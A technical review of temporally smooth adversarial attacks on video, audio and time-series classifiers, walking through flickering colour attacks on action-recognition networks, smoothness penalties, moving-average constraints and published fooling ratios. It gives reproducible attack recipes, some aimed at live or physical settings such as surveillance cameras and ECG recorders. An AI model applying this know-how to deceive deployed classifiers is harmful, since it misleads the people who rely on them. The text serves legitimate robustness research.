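# Temporally smooth adversarial attacks on video and audio classifiers

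## What is an adversarial perturbation, and when is it smooth in time?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. Around 2013, researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test scores mislabeled photographs after changes too faint for a person to see. They have since found the same weakness in networks that process text, sound and video.

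Unlike photographs, video and audio unfold over time, so an attacker who alters a recording also chooses whether the alteration changes abruptly or gradually from one moment to the next. Gradual changes are attractive because they are common in ordinary recordings and don't arouse suspicion. Clouds pass, lamps warm up, and cameras adjust their exposure. The evidence on whether gradual perturbations still fool classifiers is uneven, because researchers have tested them fairly directly on video and on simple one-dimensional signals such as sensor readings, but very little on audio.

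### What the classifiers take in and return

A video classifier takes a short clip of fixed length. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes attacks on four networks that recognise human actions such as ironing or juggling. I3D takes 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, and the other three (R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D) take 16 frames of 112 by 112. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an I3D clip contains about 13.5 million numbers and a 16-frame clip about 600,000. Each network outputs 400 probabilities, one for each action in the training data, and the most probable action becomes the label.

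The length of a clip limits how slowly a perturbation can vary within it. At 25 frames a second, the rate of the camera that Pony and colleagues used, 90 frames last 3.6 seconds and 16 frames last 0.64 seconds. A lighting change that takes a minute is practically constant within either clip.

An audio classifier starts from a waveform, a sequence of air pressure measurements taken thousands of times a second (16,000 is a common rate for speech). Most systems first turn the waveform into a spectrogram by cutting the recording into overlapping windows of a few hundredths of a second and computing how much energy each window holds at each frequency. A network can process the spectrogram much like an image, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The output may be a spoken command, the identity of a speaker or a type of sound, while a speech recogniser returns a whole transcript.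 "Slow" is harder to define for audio than for video, because a signal that changes little from one sample to the next can still oscillate several times within one window.

A univariate time series, which has one number per time step, is simpler than either video or audio. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran smooth and abrupt attacks on 128 public datasets of this kind. Their work matters for audio because a waveform is also a univariate time series, though it is far longer and changes faster than most of the series in those datasets.

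### What the attacker adds, and what the attacker knows

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the original recording x, and the classifier receives x + δ. The perturbation has one value per time step for audio, or one frame per time step for video. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, which is usually harder to achieve. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies both as "evasion attacks", which alter the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training.

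Without a limit on the size of δ, the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could swap in a different video. Researchers therefore cap δ with a norm, a single number that measures its size. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value in δ, and the mean absolute size is the average of the absolute values. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, depends on every value but gives large ones more weight. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) allowed a maximum norm of 10 on images whose own maximum norm averages about 250, or a Euclidean norm of 2,000 on images that average about 50,000, so both limits were about 4 percent of the image average.

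The norm of a perturbation only approximates how noticeable it is to people. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, define an audio attack as one where listeners cannot tell the altered recording from the original and the norm of δ stays below a limit. A change can stay below the limit and still be noticeable, since even a faint click can be easy to hear in a silent passage. A much larger change can be inaudible under loud music.

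Researchers usually score an attack by its fooling ratio, or attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The definition varies slightly between papers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count every image whose label changes, including images that the network had already mislabelled, whereas Pony and colleagues first discard the videos that the network already got wrong. The two methods give similar results for an accurate classifier but can differ greatly for a poor one.

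Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, and NIST counts it as a form of white-box attack. A defence's results don't mean much unless it can withstand adaptive attacks.

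Another property that affects how practical an attack is is universality, which means that a single perturbation δ works on many different inputs. This matters for live video because an attacker cannot tailor a perturbation to footage that does not exist yet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built universal perturbations by going through 10,000 training images one at a time. Whenever the current δ failed to fool the network on an image, they computed the smallest additional change that would alter the image's label, added it to δ, and brought the result back within the size limit. With a maximum norm of 10, the finished perturbations changed the labels of 78 to 94 percent of 50,000 new images, depending on the network.

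The other property is transfer, which means that a perturbation computed on one model can also fool another. In the same experiments, each perturbation also fooled the five networks it was not made for, at rates between 39 and 74 percent. Transfer makes white-box methods a threat to black-box models, because an attacker can compute δ on their own model and then try it on someone else's. These rates come from still images and networks from 2016, so they show that transfer happens but are weak evidence of how often it happens in video.

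All of this assumes that the attacker can edit the file. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) separate such digital attacks from physical ones, which change the scene in front of the camera, and they list a flickering LED lamp among the physical tools. Their claim that faint perturbations lose their effect under real imaging conditions looks too strong as a general rule. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed faintly perturbed images on an office printer and photographed them with a hand-held phone, and the classifier still mislabelled a large fraction of them.

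### A gradient attack, step by step

Training a neural network adjusts its weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. A gradient attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. For each number in the input, the gradient gives whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and at what rate. Computing the gradient takes one pass of back-propagation, which training also uses.

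Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every input value by the same amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

δ = ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here J is the cost, y the correct label and ∇J the gradient with respect to the input. The method discards the size of the gradient because a limit on the maximum norm lets each input value change by up to ε independently of the others, and changing any value by less than ε reduces the effect.

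Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such tiny changes matter. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε. A short video clip has about 600,000 inputs. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

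The attack works, but it is less certain that linearity is why neural networks fail. A network built from common components is exactly linear only within small regions of its input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed straight lines from an input in the gradient-sign direction and found that the original and perturbed inputs lie in different linear regions, and that these lines cross more region boundaries than lines in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the linear account. A looser version may still hold, since a function can pass through many small linear regions and still increase fairly steadily.

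Kurakin and colleagues turned the single step into an iterated attack, which later work calls the basic iterative method. For pixel values from 0 to 255 it runs as follows:

1. Start from the unaltered input.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost at the current, partly altered input.
3. Raise each value by a small step α where its gradient is positive, and lower it by α where the gradient is negative.
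4. Clip the result: pull back any value that has moved more than ε from its original, or that has left the range 0 to 255.
5. Return to step 2.

Each round of the iterated attack computes xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y))). Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of rounds to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so a limit of ε = 16 gives 20 rounds, enough for any pixel to change by the full limit. A targeted version instead steps in the direction that lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants. At small limits, the iterated attack, which recomputes the gradient in every round, fooled the network more often than the single step did, with finer changes to the image. None of these methods guarantees success on a given input.

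None of the five steps links the perturbation's value at one time step to its value at the next. If the gradient is positive at one time step and negative at the next, the attack pushes the two values towards opposite limits, and clipping stops them there. Pialla and colleagues found that when they applied the method to time series, the perturbations often formed a sawtooth between −ε and +ε that was easy to see against a smooth signal.

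### Shapes in time

A perturbation can take four broad shapes in time. It can be constant, adding the same value or frame at every step, or it can vary slowly. It can also be unconstrained, taking whatever value works best for the attack at each step, which in practice often produces flicker or sawtooth. Finally, it can be zero except at a few moments. A perturbation is smooth if its value changes little from one time step to the next. This includes slowly varying perturbations and, as a limiting case, constant ones. An abrupt perturbation jumps between time steps or occupies only a few of them.

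Smoothness in time is independent of smoothness in space. A fixed pattern of speckles laid over every frame is rough in space but constant in time. The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues shifts the colour of the whole frame by one uniform amount, so it has no spatial detail, but the shift can change sharply or gently from frame to frame. The perturbation needs only three numbers per frame, or 270 for an I3D clip.

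Smoothness is a property of δ, the difference between the altered recording and the original, so an altered video can look continuous even when δ is not smooth. Suppose an attacker digitally paints a sticker onto a passing car. The sticker moves with the car and looks natural, but at any fixed pixel it crosses, δ jumps away from zero when the sticker arrives and back to zero when it leaves. An altered video can also contain jumps when δ is smooth, for example when an attacker adds a gentle drift in brightness to a film with hard cuts. Temporal consistency is a broader term that means agreement between neighbouring parts of a recording, either in their content or in a model's outputs on them. A smooth δ tends to preserve the consistency of the content, but so do some perturbations that are not smooth.

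### Measuring size and smoothness

Pony and colleagues report the thickness and roughness of every attack. Thickness is the mean absolute size of the perturbation, as a percentage of the input's full range. Roughness is the mean absolute change in the perturbation between neighbouring time steps, on the same scale. They count the last frame as a neighbour of the first. This suits a perturbation that a lamp repeats, because a jump between those two frames would be as visible as any other.

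Thickness and roughness share a scale, so they are easy to compare. Over a full cycle, roughness is at most twice thickness, because the step between two values can never exceed the sum of their absolute sizes. Pony and colleagues computed two perturbations for one deliberately difficult juggling clip, and both fooled I3D. When they minimised size alone, thickness was 2.97 percent and roughness was 4.84 percent, a ratio of 1.6, not far from the maximum of 2. When they minimised change over time instead, roughness fell to 2.20 percent, but thickness rose two and a half times to 7.45 percent, a ratio of 0.3.

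Total variation is the sum of the absolute changes between neighbouring time steps, which is roughness before averaging. Pialla and colleagues leave out the change from the last step back to the first, so a spike in the first step counts as one jump rather than the two counted in the cyclic version.

The second difference, which is δ at the previous step minus twice δ at the current step plus δ at the next step, measures how sharply the perturbation bends, while roughness measures how fast it changes. A straight ramp rises at every step, but its second difference is zero throughout. Pialla and colleagues average the square of the second difference over a series to get a smoothness score, where lower means smoother. They offer a proof that the score orders any two series correctly, but it relies on an upper bound, which does not establish the ordering, so it is safer to treat the score as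 a definition of smoothness. They also refer to smoother samples in one place and smoother perturbations in another, but a smooth perturbation can still produce a jagged sample if the original signal is jagged.

All these measures grow with the size of the perturbation. Doubling δ doubles its roughness and quadruples its squared second difference, so a perturbation can score better just by being smaller. Pialla and colleagues found that clipping one of their attacks improved its smoothness ranking, which they attributed to the lower amplitude. A fair comparison holds size fixed or reports it alongside the smoothness score.

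### An example over eight frames

The four sequences below are perturbations of an eight-frame clip, which is treated as a cycle. Each number is added to the brightness of one whole frame. All four sequences have a mean absolute size of 2, which can stand for a thickness of 2 percent.

| Perturbation | Peak | Mean absolute step | Total variation | Mean squared step | Mean squared second difference |
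|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth: 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 3, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Alternating: 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 64 |
| Spike: 16, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 192 |

A limit on peak size puts the smooth sequence at a disadvantage to the alternating one. Under a cap of 2, the alternating sequence fits unchanged, while the smooth one has to shrink by half, to a mean size of 1. Shifting the smooth sequence down by 2 instead, so that it swings from −2 to 2, gives a mean size of 1.5. This is still smaller than the alternating sequence's mean size, because a sequence that moves gradually between its extremes has to spend time near zero, while the alternating one jumps directly between them. If an experiment compares smooth and abrupt attacks at the same maximum norm and the smooth one does worse,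 some of the gap may come from the choice of norm.

Roughness also has a weakness, since it cannot distinguish flicker from a spike. The alternating sequence and the spike both score 4, the maximum for their thickness, though on a screen one would be a steady shimmer and the other a single flash. Their total variation is also equal, as is their mean absolute second difference (8 in both cases). Squaring the differences breaks the tie, because one huge jump then adds more to the score than many moderate ones. Reporting the peak also separates them, since it is 16 for the spike and 2 for the flicker. The high peak makes a spike easy to spot in practice. Pialla and colleagues point out that an attack on a single data point needs an extreme value to change the label, and that anyone looking at the plotted series would notice it.

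## How are perturbations made to change slowly?

A gradient attack tends to produce sawtooth patterns because it adjusts every time step separately. To make the perturbation gradual, the attacker has to tie each step to its neighbours, and researchers have done this in two ways. Some add a penalty to the attack's objective that grows with the amount of change over time. Others construct δ so that it cannot change quickly, for example by making it a moving average. A penalty doesn't guarantee a smooth perturbation, because it still allows a sharp change wherever that helps the attack enough. Restricting δ guarantees some smoothness, but may exclude every perturbation that would fool the classifier.

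### Penalties on change

The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues, which adds one colour offset to each whole frame, looks for the δ that minimises

λ · (β₁D₁(δ) + β₂D₂(δ)) + (1/N) · Σₙ ℓ(F(Xₙ + δ), tₙ)

X₁ to X_N are the videos under attack (N is 1 for a single-clip attack), tₙ is the correct label of video n, and F returns the network's probabilities. The thickness term D₁ is the mean squared offset. The roughness term D₂ is the mean squared first difference plus the mean squared second difference. By default, λ is 1 and β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5. Because both terms use squares, the attack only approximately minimises the thickness and roughness that Pony and colleagues report.

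The last part, ℓ, is a margin loss. Let d be the probability of the correct label, minus the highest probability of any other label, plus a margin m. Then:

- ℓ = d while the correct label is ahead
- ℓ = d²/m once another label has overtaken it
- ℓ = 0 once that other label leads by m or more

Once the wrong label leads by the margin m, the adversarial loss is zero, so the optimiser can lower the total loss only by reducing the thickness and roughness penalties. In one run with m = 0.05, thickness and roughness grew until the label changed at round 40, then soon began to fall. By round 600, the wrong label's lead had settled at 0.05. The adversarial loss includes a squared middle piece because the optimiser had trouble converging when the loss switched abruptly between success and failure.

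The Smooth Gradient Method of Pialla and colleagues, for one-dimensional series, minimises

−μ · KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + α · ‖δ‖² + λ · Σₜ |δₜ₊₁ − δₜ|

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities have moved from their original values. The second term limits the size of δ, and the third is the total variation of δ, also known as a fused-lasso penalty. All three weights are 1 by default, and setting λ to 0 gives the plain Gradient Method.

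Unlike the margin loss, the divergence never levels off, so this attack keeps trading smoothness for confidence after the label has changed. The divergence can also be large without a label change. If a classifier gives two classes 60 and 40 percent, swapping them changes the label but yields a divergence of only 0.08, while moving to 99 and 1 percent keeps the label and yields about 1.2. A large divergence without a label change should occur only on inputs the classifier was unsure of. Gradient descent would make no progress from δ = 0, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Pialla and colleagues avoid this by starting from a random δ.

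In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers of electrocardiograms, the voltage traces that doctors use to diagnose heart rhythms. They penalized the variance of the perturbation's first differences, which are the steps from each sample to the next. They wanted a measure of shape, because people comparing line plots look at the overall pattern more than at individual values. Dynamic time warping, an established measure that stretches two curves to line them up, also compares shape, but a differentiable version took 12.28 seconds of processor time per round, against 0.05 for the variance. Any straight ramp scores zero because all its steps are equal, although Chen and colleagues write that a score of zero means a constant perturbation. If the perturbation repeats as a cycle, its steps add up to zero, so the variance is the mean squared step.

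For speech, Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, uses a total variation penalty over several step sizes at once:

Σₖ (1/(T − k)) · Σₜ |Δₜ₊ₖ − Δₜ|

The tool alters a person's recordings before publication so that voice-cloning software extracts the wrong vocal identity from them. The penalty compares frames of Δ that are k apart, where Δ is the change to the spectrogram, T is its number of time frames, and k runs over a chosen set of step sizes. Neighbouring frames are 16 milliseconds apart. With k = 1 alone, a slow swing adds very little to the penalty at each step. A larger k compares frames further apart, so it penalises the swing more. A single step size k misses any oscillation that repeats exactly every k frames, so the penalty uses a mixture of step sizes. Xu used the penalty against two of the four cloning systems in the experiments.

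This smoothness applies to the spectrogram, not the waveform. Xu works with the logarithm of the spectrogram, where adding a constant at one frequency multiplies the loudness at that frequency by a fixed factor. A perturbation that never changes over time therefore acts like a fixed equaliser setting, and the waveform it adds still oscillates as fast as the speech.

### Squared and absolute penalties

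Suppose a perturbation has to rise from 0 to 8 over eight steps, either in a single jump or by 1 at each step. The absolute differences add up to 8 either way, so a total variation penalty is the same for both and only discourages going up and coming back down again. The squared differences add up to 64 for the jump and 8 for the gradual rise, so a squared penalty favors spreading the change out.

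Squared and absolute penalties also treat small changes differently. The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks with the size of the change, so the penalty has little effect on small changes. The gradient of an absolute penalty is equally strong however small the change is, so the penalty reduces a change to zero unless the change helps the attack enough to offset it. The typical result is a series of plateaus with occasional jumps. This is the usual reason for choosing a fused lasso in statistics, where the jumps mark the points at which something changed. Ordinary gradient descent, which Pialla and colleagues use, only gets near such plateaus because its updates keep pushing the changes past zero.

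The Smooth Gradient Method restricts jumps less than its name suggests. It removes sawtooth well because every reversal adds to the penalty, but a single jump to a new level adds no more than a ramp to the same level. Pialla and colleagues compare attacks by their mean squared second difference, a smoothness score that penalises such jumps heavily, so a good score is some evidence that large jumps are rare in practice. An attacker who wanted to rule them out would do better to penalise squared differences, either alone or together with the existing penalty.

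### What a squared penalty costs at each frequency

Squared penalties have a convenient property: their cost splits exactly by frequency. Take a perturbation that oscillates at f cycles per frame, δₜ = A cos(2πft). Its first difference is

δₜ₊₁ − δₜ = −2A sin(πf) · sin(2πf(t + ½))

which is another oscillation at the same frequency, with its height multiplied by 2 sin(πf). Squaring gives a weight of 4 sin²(πf). The second difference applies the same operation twice, so its weight is the square of that, 16 sin⁴(πf). A cyclic perturbation is a sum of such oscillations, and when the squares are added up over the whole cycle the cross terms between different frequencies cancel. The total penalty is then each component's energy times its weight.

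The highest possible f is 0.5 cycles per frame, which describes a value that alternates on every frame. At 30 frames a second, this is 15 Hz. The table gives the weights at that frame rate. The last column shows how much of each component gets through, relative to a constant offset, under the default settings of Pony and colleagues.

| Frequency | First-difference weight | Second-difference weight | Share that gets through |
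|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Hz (constant) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 Hz | 0.044 | 0.0019 | 96% |
| 2 Hz | 0.17 | 0.030 | 83% |
| 5 Hz | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 10 Hz | 3 | 9 | 8% |
| 15 Hz | 4 | 16 | 5% |

The first-difference penalty is about 92 times as large for a 15 Hz component as for a 1 Hz component of equal size, and the second-difference penalty is about 8,400 times as large. The gap is far smaller in the actual attack because the thickness term weights all frequencies equally. With β₁ and β₂ both at 0.5, the total weight is about 0.52 at 1 Hz and 10.5 at 15 Hz, a ratio of 20. For the same total penalty, the 1 Hz component can therefore be about four and a half times as large as the 15 Hz component.

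The last column assumes that the classifier responds roughly linearly to small perturbations. The δ that achieves a given effect with the smallest penalty then contains each frequency in proportion to its strength in the gradient, divided by its weight in the penalty. A squared penalty therefore acts like a low-pass filter on the gradient, letting slow components through and weakening fast ones. With the default settings, it halves components at about 4 Hz. If a network is sensitive enough to fast flicker, some will remain in the perturbation.

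Pony and colleagues added the second-difference term to suppress spikes. It does, but it penalizes flicker even more. Replacing the first difference with the second triples the squared penalty on a one-frame spike and quadruples it on steady alternation. The increase is smaller for a spike because a spike contains low frequencies as well as high ones.

Whether a perturbation counts as slow depends on the time step over which change is measured. On a waveform with 16,000 samples a second, a first-difference penalty penalises an 8,000 Hz tone about 2,600 times as heavily as a 100 Hz hum. The penalty therefore favours low-pitched perturbations, but these can start and stop as suddenly as high-pitched ones. Xu penalises changes between spectrogram frames, which is much closer to what a listener would call gradual.

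None of the difference penalties discourages a constant offset, which could be a mistake for plotted data. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) treats the constant component as the most visible part of a perturbation and aims for attacks with less low-frequency content. Chen and colleagues avoid the issue by keeping the altered trace at mean zero and variance one, though they did so because a classifier that normalises its input would otherwise remove part of the perturbation.

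### Perturbations that cannot change quickly

The most direct restriction is to give the attacker fewer numbers to choose. The flickering attack's three numbers per frame can still alternate from one frame to the next, so the attack must be limited to fewer frequencies. In a 90-frame clip at 25 frames a second, the frequency components are multiples of 0.28 Hz, and only three are below 1 Hz. Each takes two numbers, its amplitude and phase, and the constant takes one more, which makes 7 numbers per colour and 21 in all, instead of 270. In a 16-frame clip at the same rate, the lowest frequency above zero is 1.6 Hz, so a 1 Hz limit would leave only a fixed tint.

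Chen and colleagues also restrict the perturbation's frequencies, but they remove the slowest changes. In their second attack, the attacker injects a signal while the patient's heart is being recorded. The recording device filters out drift below 0.05 Hz and mains hum at 50 or 60 Hz, so it would also remove any part of the perturbation at those frequencies. In each round, Chen and colleagues therefore convert the perturbation to frequencies, set those bands to zero and convert it back.

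A moving average is the other common restriction. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that standard attacks left square-wave artefacts on heart traces that no heart would produce. They computed the perturbation instead as

δ = (1/5) · Σᵢ θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ)

θ is a free sequence with one value per time step, and ⊛ is convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights K follow a bell curve. Han and colleagues averaged five such curves, the narrowest 5 steps wide with a standard deviation of 1 and the widest 19 steps wide with a standard deviation of 10. The attack then works as follows:

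1. Run 20 rounds of an ordinary iterated attack with a limit of ε = 10, and use the resulting perturbation as the starting θ.
2. Smooth θ to get δ, and add δ to the trace.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, through the smoothing.
4. Move each value of θ by 1 in the direction that raises the loss, and clip θ to ±10.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 40 rounds.

If the perturbation is smoothed in every round of the attack, the attack always measures the effect of the perturbation that the classifier will actually receive. Smoothing only after an ordinary attack has finished is simpler, but it discards fast components that the attack may depend on.

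The weights are positive and add up to one, so δ can never exceed the limit on θ. The average of the five curves has a central weight of about 0.165, so if θ flips from −10 to +10 in one step, δ moves by only 3.3, compared with 20 without smoothing. A θ that keeps alternating between −10 and +10 shrinks to about 4 percent of its height. This is close to the 5 percent that the default penalties of Pony and colleagues let through, but here the reduction holds for every perturbation the attack can produce. The attack still changed the diagnosis for 74 percent of the traces the network had originally classified correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest combining the moving average with their penalty, and the two methods are compatible.

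Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, give the most general form of the low-pass idea. Their work concerns smoothness in space, in still images, but the mathematics carries over to time. They define roughness as the energy left in a perturbation r after subtracting a blurred copy of it, ‖r − r ∗ h‖², where h is the blur. Any low-pass filter can serve as h, so the definition can match whatever a particular camera or viewer would miss. To build the perturbation, they approximate the boundary between two labels as flat near the image, take the direction w that leads straight across it, and blur w with a filter g. They then travel along the blurred direction far enough to reach the boundary:

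r = [wᵀ(x_p − x) / wᵀ(g ∗ w)] · (g ∗ w)

Here x_p is a nearby boundary point found by an ordinary attack. Because real boundaries curve, the procedure repeats until the label changes.

If most of w is fast variation, blurring removes most of it, so the denominator in the formula becomes small and r has to be large. Dabouei and colleagues found that this often pushed pixels outside their valid range. Ordinary clipping then spoils the smoothness, because it cuts each value back separately and leaves a sharp edge between clipped and unclipped pixels. They instead blur the map of out-of-range pixels with the same filter g, subtract a correction in that blurred shape, and repeat until every pixel is valid.

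The same problem can arise over time. Pony and colleagues clip the altered video to valid pixel values, so a gradual increase in brightness has no effect where the picture is already white. If the video then cuts to a dark scene, the change that the network receives can jump. Xu's method ends every round by forcing each spectrogram value back within a tolerance, which depends on how well the original speech would mask the change. This strictly limits the perturbation's size, but the masking can change sharply between frames, and the clipped perturbation would change with it. Xu also allows small changes to audible parts of the speech, so the perturbation may be audible even within the limit.

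Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, considered both approaches for images and argued for the restriction. A penalty on differences between neighbours passes information only a short distance in each round, so smoothing a large area takes many rounds, each requiring a full pass through the network. Building the smoothing into the perturbation makes the result smooth from the first round. This argument has little force for smoothing a 90-frame clip over time with several hundred rounds. It would matter more for a waveform with tens of thousands of samples, or for a method that runs only 80 rounds, as Xu's does. Xu's larger step sizes help because they link distant frames directly.

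| Method | How it limits change | What holds for every result | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony and colleagues | Squared first and second differences | Valid pixel values | A jump that helps the attack enough |
| Pialla and colleagues | Absolute first differences | No fixed limit on size or steps | Plateaus separated by jumps |
| Xu | Absolute differences at several step sizes | Every spectrogram value within its tolerance | Jumps where the tolerance jumps |
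| Han and colleagues | Moving average | Size at most ε, each step at most about ε/3 | Failure to change the label |

### When the attacker cannot choose the starting point

A perturbation computed for one clip is designed to start on the clip's first frame, but a live classifier cuts a continuous stream into clips at points the attacker doesn't know. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) measured the effect of misalignment on C3D, a network that takes 16 frames at a time. It ran the basic iterative method on overlapping clips and compared the resulting perturbations for the same video frame. When the frame was fifth in one clip and ninth in another, the correlation between its two perturbations was only 0.39. The attack's success rate fell as the clip's actual start moved away from the expected one, then recovered as the offset approached a full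 clip and the perturbation realigned with the clip.

The solution in that paper was to repeat one 16-frame perturbation indefinitely and train it to work from any starting frame. Roll(δ, τ) denotes δ moved along by τ frames, with the frames that fall off one end returning at the other. Pony and colleagues use the same operation. In every round, and for every video, they draw a random shift τ and compute the loss on X + Roll(δ, τ). Over many rounds this minimises the average loss across all shifts:

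average over τ of ℓ(F(X + Roll(δ, τ)), t) + the penalties on δ

The penalties need no adjustment, because they already treat δ as a cycle and give the same value at every shift.

Chen and colleagues did much the same for heart traces, drawing on Expectation Over Transformation, which optimises an attack over random versions of the conditions it will meet. They set a minimum size for the perturbation as well as a maximum. The minimum keeps the perturbation strong enough to work under most shifts, and they expected it to help the attack transfer to other recordings of the same type.

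An attack that works well on average over shifts can fail at a few of them. But with only 16 or 90 possible shifts, an attacker can test the perturbation at each one before using it.

Smoothness gives some tolerance to timing errors even without this training. A delay of one frame replaces each value of δ with its neighbour's, so the average error equals the roughness. For the smoother of the two juggling perturbations described earlier, that error is less than a third of the perturbation's size, while for the other it is larger than the perturbation. This tolerance covers delays of a frame or two, but a delay of half a cycle can reverse even a slow perturbation, and only a constant one stays the same at every delay.

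## Can changes in light and colour fool video classifiers?

Changes in light and colour can fool a video classifier if the attacker knows the network and can edit the file. Pony and colleagues fooled I3D on all of the several hundred videos they tried, using only small shifts in the colour of whole frames. It is less clear whether slow shifts are enough, because most of the perturbations they report change several times a second, including all the ones that work on videos the attacker has never seen.

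The flickering attack is still the most direct test of whether changes in light and colour can fool video classifiers. Other researchers have since run it on more networks or built their own attacks from modulated light, but there is very little data on how slowly the light can change before the attack stops working.

### How often the flickering attack succeeds

The test videos came from Kinetics-400, a collection of about 275,000 clips of 400 human actions. Pony and colleagues attacked I3D through the part that processes colour frames. I3D can also have a second part, which they considered an easier target, that processes optical flow (the estimated motion of each pixel). R(2+1)D, R3D and MC3 are all 18-layer residual networks, but they differ in how they combine filtering over space with filtering over time.

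The attacks differ in how widely a single perturbation must work. The easiest version uses a new perturbation for each video. For the class version, Pony and colleagues picked 100 actions at random, computed one perturbation for each, and tested it on other videos of the same action. They computed the universal perturbations, which are meant to work on any video, on about 20,000 videos and tested them on 5,000 others. In the hardest version, the perturbation must also work whichever frame it starts on.

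| Attack | Network | Fooling ratio | Thickness | Roughness | Roughness ÷ thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video | I3D | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% | 0.83 |
| One video | R(2+1)D | 93.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| One class | I3D | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% | 0.82 |
| Universal | I3D | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% | 1.01 |
| Universal | R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 18.1% | 21.0% | 1.16 |
| Universal | MC3 | 77.1% | 18.3% | 24.5% | 1.34 |
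| Universal | R3D | 90.3% | 17.8% | 25.5% | 1.43 |
| Universal, any starting frame | I3D | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 0.78 |

The last column is arithmetic on the published averages and does not appear in the paper.

A thickness of 1 percent is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary video file. The universal perturbation for I3D averages about 40 levels, so a perturbation that works on any video needs roughly 15 times as much change as one made for a single video. The class version already needs most of that increase. Its fooling ratio has a standard deviation of almost 12 points across the 100 actions, so some actions are much harder to disguise than others.

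Dropping synchronisation lowers the fooling ratio on I3D by ten points and makes the perturbation somewhat thicker and less rough. The lower roughness fits the earlier argument that gradual perturbations tolerate timing errors better, though this is only one comparison.

Universal perturbations for still images need far less change than flicker does. Those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, described earlier, worked on most images with a peak change of about 4 percent. When Pony and colleagues limited universal flicker to 5 percent, it fooled their four networks only 23 to 41 percent of the time. The networks and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but I would expect a gap because an attacker can adjust about 150,000 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and at most a few hundred when adding flicker to a whole clip.

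### Computed flicker against random flicker

Strong flicker disturbs a network even without optimisation. To find out how much the optimisation adds, Pony and colleagues made random versions of each universal perturbation. One shuffled the perturbation's values across frames and colour channels. Another switched at random between the perturbation's lowest and highest values, and a milder one drew values uniformly from the range between them. They repeated the comparison with the peak limited to 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of the brightness range.

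Each cell below gives three fooling ratios in percent, for the computed perturbation, the shuffled one and the one that jumps between extremes.

| Peak limit | I3D | R(2+1)D | R3D | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2 / 11.9 / 12.2 | 23.3 / 9.4 / 9.0 | 34.3 / 16.4 / 15.8 | 41.3 / 16.5 / 17.4 |
| 10% | 58.4 / 22.9 / 23.6 | 47.2 / 18.3 / 19.2 | 70.4 / 31.9 / 36.7 | 55.3 / 25.9 / 30.0 |
| 15% | 78.1 / 29.3 / 34.2 | 62.7 / 28.7 / 28.1 | 83.4 / 44.6 / 48.6 | 73.3 / 35.3 / 36.4 |
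| 20% | 93.0 / 42.0 / 48.0 | 79.0 / 39.0 / 42.0 | 90.3 / 57.6 / 54.6 | 77.1 / 47.1 / 44.0 |

The uniform draws did worst, with 22 to 37 percent at the highest limit.

Shuffling is the most informative control because it doesn't change the size of the perturbation. On I3D at the 20 percent limit, it cuts the fooling ratio from 93 to 42 percent, so more than half of the effect depends on which value goes to which frame and colour. A perturbation that jumps between extremes is larger on average than the computed one, but fools the classifier only about half as often.

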